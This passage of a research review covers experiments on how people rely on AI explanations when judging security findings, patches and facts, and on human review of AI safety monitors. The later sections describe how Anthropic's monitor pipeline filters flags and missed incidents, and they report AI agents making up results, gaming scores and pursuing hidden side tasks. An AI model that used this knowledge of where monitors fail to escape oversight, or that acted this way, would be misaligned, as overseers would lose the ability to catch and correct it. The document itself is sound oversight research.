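Papenmeier and colleagues found that a bad explanation can even reduce trust. They asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label them again with the help of a classifier. Each participant was given a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted either the four words that had most influenced its decision, four random words (an unfaithful explanation), or nothing. After exclusions, 286 people remained, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations of accuracy and highlighting.

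With the 76% classifier, average trust was 2.6 out of 5 without highlights, 2.6 with faithful highlights and 2.2 with random ones. People also felt they understood the classifier less well when the highlights were random. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered trust, from 3.0 to 2.7. Trust in the 3% classifier was low whatever it highlighted. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did.

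Some participants made the same mistake as the 76% classifier in the first round of labelling. In the second round, they corrected it 19% of the time when they saw random highlights, compared with 5% when they saw none. But when the classifier was right and the participant had been wrong, random highlights reduced the share who accepted the correction from 33% to 19%. The visibly bad explanations seem to have made people more sceptical of the classifier whether or not it was right. Papenmeier and colleagues caution that these behavioural results are ambiguous and vary a lot.

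The results on trust conflict less than they seem to, because some bad explanations are easier to spot than others. Anyone who reads a short tweet can see that randomly highlighted words such as "the" and "today" are not offensive. An empty sentence about pensions or healthy food is grammatical, relevant and true, so nothing about it looks wrong. A safety tool's fixed warning text usually resembles these empty sentences more than the random highlights.

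### Persuasive explanations for wrong advice

A language model can write a fluent case for almost any recommendation, including a bad one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied how such arguments affect evaluators' decisions. They did a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs a competition for ideas that address social problems. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real submissions, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to advance or reject each submission, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

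In a working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 points more often than those without one when the criterion was subjective. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria. A rationale may have less influence when evaluators can check the criterion themselves.

A conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Evaluators followed the recommendation more often when the rationale was more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. Those who saw only a recommendation and those who also saw a rationale both made better decisions than those without AI help, but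 adding the rationale brought no further improvement.

The 2026 version of the research is more negative about explanations. Wright reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, even though evaluators followed those more often. The rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think rationales suppress "productive overrides", where a person is right to overrule the AI, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

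The accounts agree that adding a written rationale made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. They disagree on whether people given rationales still did better than people with no AI. Until that is clear, it is safer to conclude that the rationales did not improve decisions than that they cancelled the benefit of the AI's help.

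"Wrong" also has a looser meaning here than in the other experiments. A recommendation was wrong if it differed from the expert panel's judgement, and experts can reasonably disagree about which ideas are promising. The researchers did not plant false statements in the rationales, so a rationale for a wrong rejection could have described the submission accurately but given too much weight to its faults. The experiment therefore measured whether people accepted bad recommendations, not whether they noticed false reasons.

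A medical study suggests something similar. Primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, including a prediction alone and explanations by a language model. The explanations did more harm than good in some situations, according to DHInsights's (2026) report on the study.

### Applying the results to security reviewers

Most participants in these experiments could not easily check the AI's answer, sometimes by design. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the researchers wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer, because people who can solve the problem themselves don't need the explanation. A security reviewer can often check the answer more easily. When an explanation is as easy to check as the claim about `cache_remove`, the experiments probably overstate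 how gullible a reviewer would be. When checking takes much longer, the reviewer is closer to the position of a junior doctor with an X-ray.

Training helps, but the experiments give no reason to think it is enough. The bird experts stuck to their own answers more often than non-experts did, which protected them from some wrong advice but also made them reject correct advice more often, particularly when the photographs were wrong. Skilled security reviewers may likewise resist false alarms well but dismiss a real bug too quickly when its explanation is bad. Kayser and colleagues' participants also had relevant training, and written explanations still led them to accept more wrong suggestions. Something similar may happen to a reviewer who knows the programming language well but has never seen the project.

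The bird experts gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage that reviewers usually lack. Someone who opens a scanner's alert sees the verdict and explanation first, and may have no opinion of their own to compare them with.

The experiments also used an unusually high share of wrong or misleading explanations. Spitzer and colleagues showed one group twelve wrong explanations in a row, and Cabitza and colleagues used misleading explanations for 12 of their 19 puzzles. In the audits of AI reviewers, wrong explanations for correct verdicts were often much rarer. Frequent bad explanations give people many chances to notice a problem. When bad explanations are rare, reviewers may stop reading closely after a long series of good ones and miss the next bad one. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether this happens.

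How often the AI is right also affects the results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that if an AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer will do well with any kind of explanation, and an experiment can't distinguish them from people who actually evaluate what the AI says. Spitzer and colleagues' main task has this problem, since participants could have earned a perfect score by accepting every answer without reading it.

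The biggest difference from code review is what people do next. Participants only had to pick a label, so someone who accepted the wrong explanation that a house was Georgian because of its geometric forms was still scored as correct. High accuracy with correct advice and wrong explanations therefore doesn't show that code reviewers would do well, because the repair depends on why the code is wrong. However, a developer can run tests after a repair and may find that it failed, while the people classifying buildings had only their own judgement and the style descriptions.

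The experiments are more useful for predicting what kinds of mistakes reviewers will make than how often they will make them. Reviewers are likely to miss errors in fluent text that they would notice in a more visual format, and measuring their satisfaction with a tool won't show that they are missing them. When they do notice a bad explanation, some will also reject a correct verdict.

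## Experiments with developers judging findings and fixes

Programmers can check a tool's explanation against the code, which gives them an advantage over people who classify photographs of birds or buildings. In seven experiments, people with programming experience judged a scanner's finding, a proposed patch, or code that came from AI or appeared to. Some of the explanations they read were wrong, usually because a tool had made a mistake that the researchers hadn't planned. None of the experiments planted wrong explanations in security findings and counted how many the participants identified. The closest result to a detection rate is from an experiment that planted defects in code.

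### Judging whether a finding is real

SAFE is a code editor plugin that uses a language model to explain the findings of static analysers. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) report two studies of it in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*. In the earlier study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether each reported vulnerability was real. They judged half of the findings using a prototype's GPT-4 explanations and half using the output of Qodana, an ordinary static analyser.

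Participants preferred the prototype, rating its explanations 4.24 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.45 for Qodana's. But the explanations didn't clearly make their judgements more accurate:

| Group | Correct with the prototype | Correct with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who used the prototype first | 52% | 56% |
| Ten people who used Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

Neither group did significantly better with one tool than with the other. Johnson and colleagues attribute the large gap between the groups to the order in which they used the tools. With only ten people in each, one group may simply have been better at the task.

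GPT-4 had to write the prototype's explanations in a fixed structure, and for some false alarms it described a vulnerability that didn't exist. It had the analyser's message and a code snippet but not the rule's definition, so it had to guess what the rule checked. Individual participants mentioned explanations that contradicted the analyser's verdict, a contradiction readers can spot without looking at the code. The study didn't measure how many explanations were wrong or how many of the wrong ones participants noticed.

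The redesigned plugin gives the model access to more information. Before writing an explanation, the model must look up the rule that matched and read the code at both ends of the data path that the analyser reported. It can search the rest of the project, but it can't change code or overrule the analyser.

In the later study, 24 people used the redesigned plugin and its predecessor for 15 minutes each. They worked through two sets of five findings from a Java web application, deciding whether each was a real vulnerability or a false alarm and proposing a fix. Five of the ten findings were false alarms. The redesigned plugin has to include an attack scenario for every finding, so some of its explanations for the false alarms probably described attacks that couldn't happen. Johnson and colleagues don't report how many did, and they didn't ask participants to identify wrong explanations.

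| Measure | Predecessor | Redesign | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | .59 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | .069 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | .21 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | .011 |

The improvement in fixes is large but uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the redesign. That figure is actually for the odds of a better rating on a four-level scale, and its 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the result is consistent with no improvement. The ratings cover only real vulnerabilities, since a false alarm has nothing to fix.

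Johnson and colleagues call the result for verdicts uninformative. The redesign could have helped or harmed people's judgement without the study detecting it. Participants took a median of 3.5 minutes per finding, so five findings needed more than the 15 minutes available. They recorded only 124 of a possible 240 decisions. Most people judged two or three findings with each version, so one extra correct answer raised a person's score by a third or a half. The set of findings also affected accuracy more than the version of the plugin did, as participants were right 41% of the time on one set and 64% on the other.

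Participants' trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, they said their trust depended on reading the code themselves, and they valued the displayed data path because it took them to the right lines quickly. Two said the plugin's notes in the code made the work easier but didn't make the assessment more believable. Another would trust the tool on a simple finding but expected it to make something up for a hard one. Twenty of the 24 participants wanted the developer to make the final judgement.

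The plugin's logs support part of this account. Of the 16 people with usable logs for the redesign, 11 jumped from a step in the data path to the code, 106 times in total. But participants still got about half of their verdicts wrong, so looking at the code often wasn't enough. Half of the participants had less than a year's experience with Java and 14 had never used a security scanner, so experienced reviewers might do better.

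### Repairing code from a wrong report

In a 2025 experiment comparing correct and incorrect reports, Mamede, Campos and colleagues (*Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*) gave 25 developers three C programs of about 100 lines, each containing a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. For each program, participants received a report from a different tool, answered questions about the vulnerability and then tried to repair it.

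One tool was CodeQL, whose short reports suggested no fix. Another was SECGen, the researchers' own program, which had GPT-4o turn CodeQL's results into a structured report with a suggested patch. The third was Amazon Q, an AI-assisted code analysis tool. The researchers rated the reports as follows:

| Program | SECGen: problem / fix | CodeQL: problem / fix | Amazon Q: problem / fix |
|---|---|---|---|
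| String translation | Partly right / right | Right / none | Wrong / wrong |
| Array extraction | Right / right | Right / none | Right / wrong |
| URL cleaning | Right / partly right | Right / none | Wrong / wrong |

SECGen's report on the first program was only partly right, even though the CodeQL result it was based on was right. The program contained two instances of the same bug, and the rewritten report probably left one out.

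Amazon Q's reports on the first and third programs resemble a right verdict with a wrong reason. Both programs were vulnerable, but Amazon Q reported something other than the actual vulnerability. Some participants noticed, though on the first program only those with some security experience did. Four novices also recognised Amazon Q's errors after they worked with the other two tools' reports. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the novices may have learned what to look for from the better reports, though by then they had also practised on other programs with the same kind of bug. The paper doesn't report how many people missed the errors, so it gives no detection rate.

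Nobody who used an Amazon Q report wrote a correct patch, including those who worked on the second program, where Amazon Q identified the right problem but suggested the wrong fix. CodeQL suggested no fix, and some of its users wrote correct patches. Bad repair advice may therefore be worse than none, although only about eight people saw each report.

The paper reports as its main result that developers took only 67% as long with SECGen's reports as with CodeQL alone, counting only correct patches. This figure comes from a statistical model that estimates 211 seconds with SECGen and 316 with CodeQL on the first program. For the second program, the same model estimates a negative time with SECGen, so the percentage is at best a rough guide.

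The evidence that SECGen led to more correct patches than CodeQL is also unclear. According to the paper's text, CodeQL users were more likely to write patches that removed the vulnerability but changed the program's behavior. The results table instead shows that they were more likely to write incorrect patches.

SECGen's users identified and located vulnerabilities about as well as CodeQL's users, so the longer explanations had no measurable effect on understanding. SECGen's advantage may have come mostly from its suggested patches, which participants could adapt. The SAFE results are similar, with a possible improvement in fixes but no clear improvement in verdicts.

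### Judging whether a patch is correct

In an older study, *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations lead developers to accept wrong patches. They built AutoSD, in which a language model proposes a cause for a bug, runs an experiment to test it, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it is ready to write a patch. The record of these steps serves as the explanation.

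Fourteen students and six professional developers each reviewed six of 12 patches, three with explanations and three without. All 12 patches passed the tests that had revealed the bugs, but four were incorrect. Participants judged five of the six patches to real-world bugs more accurately when they had explanations, including both incorrect patches in that group. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers did not blindly accept patches that came with explanations. Only about one in six people liked the explanation for one of those two incorrect patches, compared with 75% for another real-world patch.

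On one of the simpler bugs, however, accuracy fell when people saw the explanation, and those who got it wrong had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. On another bug, the explanation made people more cautious, and they said they needed more information to decide. About ten people reviewed each patch and only about half of them saw its explanation, so two or three people could reverse any of these results.

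The study measured whether people judged patches correctly, not whether they noticed errors in explanations. It also didn't report whether the explanations for the incorrect patches were false. AutoSD's explanations can include accurate values from a running program and still lead to a bad patch.

Some students said they thought through a patch themselves and then compared their reasoning with the explanation. Like the participants in the bird experiment, they had their own opinion to check the tool's output against. The professionals were less enthusiastic. They said the explanations needed rigorous checking and had limited value even after checking, and only one of the six was satisfied with AutoSD.

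AutoSD's explanations were useful partly because AutoSD had actually run the experiments they described. In a separate test without human reviewers, Kang and colleagues had the model make up the results, and the share of attempts that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. AutoSD can also signal that it has finished debugging. Patches that followed this signal were more likely than others to pass when the results were real, but less likely when they were invented. A reviewer who saw only the written record might not be able to tell invented results from real ones.

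A much larger experiment, reported in Iannone, Camporese and colleagues' *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to review patches for four real vulnerabilities in Java projects. For each vulnerability, they saw one patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing where the patches came from. They rated both, chose one and explained why.

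The experiment can't show how often reviewers accept incorrect patches, because it didn't include any. Every patch passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that it fixed the vulnerability without changing the program's original behaviour. If their check was correct, one participant was wrong to reject a patch because it "still seems to have a security vulnerability" that an attacker could probably exploit.

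Participants tended to choose the patch whose security fix they understood better. A one-point lead on that rating multiplied the odds of choosing a patch by about 2.5, and a one-point lead on preserving the program's existing functions had a similar effect. Most participants (82%) said that code comments had influenced their decisions. The models wrote these comments along with the code, so the comments were a kind of explanation. Iannone and colleagues don't report whether the comments were accurate or whether participants checked them.

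Some participants did not read closely. The questionnaire included eight simple questions about the patches, such as what a newly added method was called. The researchers had permission to use 119 responses, but discarded 26 because the person had failed at least five of these questions. The remaining 93 people included all 14 professionals. The results therefore describe fairly attentive reviewers, who may be better at noticing mistakes than reviewers in general.

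### Knowing that AI wrote the code

A label saying that AI wrote something might prompt reviewers to check it more carefully. After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a person had written one of the patches and a language model the other, although models had written both. Participants could then change their choice.

| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | Everyone |
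|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 19.0% | 7.1% | 17.2% |
| Human | 6.3% | 7.1% | 6.5% |

Students were about three times as likely to abandon the patch they had chosen if they thought a model had written it. Professionals showed no difference, but they switched only four times, which is too few to rule out a difference. Most people kept their choice whatever the researchers told them, and 73% of the written explanations didn't discuss the patch's origin. When people switched because of the label, they were avoiding AI and had not found an error.

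*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how people read code labelled as AI-generated. In the experiment, 32 software practitioners each reviewed four short Python files from open-source projects. The code predated ChatGPT, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they read it should come from the label.

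Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line passage, an increase of 60%, but the difference was negligible for very short passages. The distance their eyes jumped between points stayed the same, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. Jump distance is an indirect measure of thoroughness, and someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it.

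Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen said they used the prompt. Of these, five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code met it, seven treated it as documentation, usually reading it first to learn what the code did, and two did both. A false description is more likely to mislead someone who uses it to understand the code than someone who checks the code against it.

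One of the labelled functions did have a false description at the top, which gave the conversion as Celsius to Fahrenheit when the code converted Celsius to kelvin. The mistake resembles the stale comment in `evict_entry`, except that a reader can catch it from the function's name. The researchers also planted faults in all four files, but they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed, and they didn't score whether anyone found the faults. The experiment therefore shows that a label can attract attention, but not whether this helps people catch errors.

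### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured whether people found planted errors. They asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it had a defect that caused the required tests to fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

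One task was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the provided example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant could find it by reading the code closely or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

The researchers recorded how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results:

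| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. Counting those two, they recognised the defect in about 45% of tasks. This rate is for faulty code, and the rate for faulty explanations could be higher or lower. Detection also depends heavily on the defect, as the share of participants who fixed it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the charges task.

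Participants produced evidence that would expose the silent defect in about half of the tasks. According to the paper's conclusion, they ran tests and inspected outputs but "never produced the one piece of evidence" that would do so, which overstates the result but does describe most of the failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant had never produced evidence that revealed it. In another five, the participant had the evidence but didn't understand it, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

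Many of the unsuccessful checks were too general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. A reviewer of a security finding could similarly confirm that the flagged line exists and that the tests still pass without testing the claim that `cache_remove` frees an entry.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the tasks where they missed or failed to fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed it. Time was a better guide. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though part of the difference must be the time spent making the repair. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

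Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants also improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They made extra checks in about 92% of tasks both times, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks rather than more frequent ones, though practice may also explain some of it. The feedback didn't make their confidence any more accurate.

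An obvious failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because only six people were in the second situation. The result fits the concern that reviewers become less careful after a run of good findings.

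When the tests failed, participants saw a comment that correctly explained a real defect, and they readily identified the faulty code. The researchers didn't test a failing test paired with a comment that named the wrong cause, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failure would have led participants to examine the code themselves or the comment would have misled them.

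## Experiments on human oversight assisted by AI

A developer who doubts a scanner's explanation can usually run the code, but a person reviewing a monitor's flag usually has only a record of what an AI system did and the monitor's account of what was wrong with it. None of the experiments in this section gave people flags with planted wrong explanations. Most asked people to check facts with an AI's help, and measured how often they got the right answer or accepted the AI's answer.

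### How a monitor's flag reaches a person

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how its staff review flags in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that they use for coding and research. Two monitors read the model's work after the fact. One reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt that the model was responding to. This second monitor covers a quarter of the steps in which the most common agents use a tool, small samples of other traffic, and everything the first monitor has flagged. Its flags then go through several steps:

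1. The monitor reasons in writing and decides whether to flag what it has read. It flags about 1% of the internal traffic it covers.
2. A filter removes common kinds of false alarm, which make up about 95% of the flags.
3. A summarising tool condenses what is left and picks out the most worrying actions. About 30 summaries a week reach a researcher.
4. Researchers review roughly 50 transcripts a week by hand, counting flags from both monitors, and escalate some of them.
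5. Staff discuss serious cases on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating them.

By these figures, about one item in 2,000 gets past the filter, and a researcher may read a summary of it first. A wrong explanation could come from the monitor or from the summary. The researcher can correct either by reading the transcript, but reading all of it may take a long time because Mythos Preview's tasks often last hours or a day.

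The filter can also discard correct flags. Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later steps did not pass them on, probably because those steps emphasise the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic also tested these steps by adding five transcripts from a staff exercise to a day's traffic, and four of the five came through. The method is similar to seeding a reviewer's queue, but it tested the software rather than the reviewer.

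Anthropic's researchers have read some of the monitors' reasoning and believe it is "reasonably faithful" and doesn't leave out things the monitors noticed, but they give no error rate. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong about the case, as with `evict_entry`.

The reason given for a flag matters because it may affect how staff undo the damage, search for similar actions and change the model's training. If a monitor had described the deleted jobs as sabotage, it would have been right that something had gone wrong, but staff might have searched for other signs of hostility and overlooked the confusion that caused the deletions. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or find effective remedies.

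Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during tests for attempts to escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The person doesn't have to decide whether to allow the action, but still has to work out what happened.

### Judgements, reasoning and evidence

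*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) builds on two earlier results. In 2023, Si and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too much on a language model's wrong explanations, but that retrieved text avoided this problem. Explanations that argued both sides reduced over-reliance, but also made people less willing to accept correct answers. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code written by AI. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Models of this kind also report bugs that don't exist, and tend to report more of them as they become more thorough.

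In experiments at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI's output help people and which mislead them. Participants judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and given an overall judgement. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common judgement.

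The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while people without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, and people did better. The researchers used these harder sentences to compare ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

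| What participants saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Judgement only | Significantly better | No significant change |
| Judgement and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
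| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change |

People who saw the assistant's judgement with its evidence and reasoning gained the most accuracy when the assistant was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without help. If the gains and losses cancelled out exactly, their accuracy must have fallen by about 22 points on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

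Search results with evidence were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong. However, when the assistant was right, accuracy was about seven points lower than when its reasoning and judgement were shown too. In the debate version, participants saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This prevented the over-reliance that a single full output caused. But even when the assistant was right, participants did no better than people without help, and their accuracy was about 15 points lower than with a single full output. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debates and the bare search results.

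In a later round, after participants had more practice, their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the harder sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with judgement and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. A monitor's opinion may therefore reduce the accuracy of experienced reviewers more than that of beginners.

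These results concern wrong judgements, not wrong explanations. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's final judgement was correct, without checking each step of its reasoning, so a correct judgement with a bad reason would count as correct. They also point out that the quotations may have been sound even when the judgement was wrong, which might explain why the evidence did no harm.

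### How many wrong answers people caught

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) comes closer to measuring a detection rate. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation. Each article had five details, such as the location of the study and its main finding, and about 30% of the details shown were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, the feeding had raised breeding success by 35%.

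A third of the participants could read the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation by a language model.

| Supporting information | Time per correct decision | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
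| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The last column is an estimate from the averages in the other two. If 30% of answers are wrong and people catch a share *d* of them, then:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3

For the explanation group, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5% = −5.7 percentage points, which gives a *d* of about 41%. Irons and colleagues confirmed in their own analysis that this group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups.

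The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with explanations made up for the errors they missed by accepting more of the correct answers. They accepted about 98% of them (by the same method), while people with paragraphs accepted about 84%. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the most important difference between the groups.

Part of the effect probably comes from how the researchers set up the explanations. They told the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that "a different AI" would check it, so participants had reason to think they were getting an independent opinion. Participants also couldn't open the article, so they could reject an explanation only if something in its text seemed wrong, whereas someone reviewing a monitor's flag can normally read the transcript.

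In another respect, the 41% is probably too high. For some of the wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was wrong, contrary to its instructions. This would have alerted participants to the error, so they probably caught less than 41% of the wrong answers that came with a supporting explanation.

People who saw explanations trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3). But they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. So a survey that asked reviewers only whether they trusted a monitor's explanations could miss how those explanations affected their trust in its verdicts.

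For complex answers (lists and summaries), people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article. The groups were about equally accurate for simple answers, such as the location of a study.

### When people turn to the evidence

In one study of AI answers with links to sources, participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28% of the time. In a later study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open two evidence documents with a click, without leaving the page. The 208 participants each judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain. A control group saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

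Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Those who saw an explanation used the evidence less often, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is some evidence that people notice bad explanations and check them, but it covers only explanations that looked bad to the reader. A fluent explanation with a hidden error doesn't give the reader that reason to open the evidence.

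People tended to use the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and the evidence if they trusted it less. So the people most likely to accept a wrong explanation may also be the least likely to check it.

The experiment may understate how much people prefer evidence. In pilot sessions, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. People who review a monitor's flags have a similar choice between acting on a flag and reading further, and they are often short of time too.

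### Two candidate answers

Showing two possible answers might encourage people to think for themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long documents and deception detection. They selected 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

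On the questions used for the final results, seeing the model's two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from people adopting correct answers. The rest may be due to chance or to cases where the model's second answer was correct. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, so a participant who chose the right answer for the wrong reason counted as correct.

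Xu and colleagues also split each question into smaller ones and gave people those the model was least confident about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not improve on detecting deception. The researchers think the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive, which was the important question. A summary of a flagged transcript could fail in the same way if it described the task accurately but left out the part that would show whether the flag was right.

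People may not be able to correct a monitor's mistakes in this kind of work. SHADE-Arena, one of the deception tests, involves AI agents that may be pursuing a hidden side task. Without help, the majority answer of a few people was right on 42% of its questions, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini. On Hidden Agenda, another deception test, people and the model did about equally well (83% and 82%). Across all the tasks, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so human review can help little unless someone can identify those questions in advance.

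### The explanations that monitors write

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a monitor for only a verdict with asking it to support the verdict as well. The test has 1,505 pairs of responses to the same request. In each pair, one response is harmless and the other contains misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, following a misleading hint to a wrong answer or gaming the way the task is scored. One prompt asked the monitor only whether there was misbehaviour. The other also asked for the type of misbehaviour, a short description, a severity level and exact quotations as evidence.

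| Monitor | Missed misbehaviour: verdict only | Missed: with evidence | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors missed less when they had to provide evidence, but three of them also raised many more false alarms. Jin and Chen found much the same in code review, where the prompt also asked for the verdict first. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret text that is easy to quote. But the two prompts differ in other ways too. The longer one tells the monitor to look for "misbehavior-driven features" as well as misbehaviour, which may itself encourage more flags.

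How much these false alarms matter depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. At the rates in the table, if Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't have to give evidence, it would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 356 false alarms. If it did, it would catch about nine and raise about 574, each with a description and quotations to support it. Real traffic should produce far fewer false alarms, since many of the harmless responses in the test contain misleading hints that could set off a monitor. Anthropic's monitor flags only about 1% of the traffic it reads.

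Yang, Hu and colleagues scored only the verdicts, not whether the quotations were accurate or supported the charge. A monitor that flagged insecure code but quoted a harmless line would get full credit.

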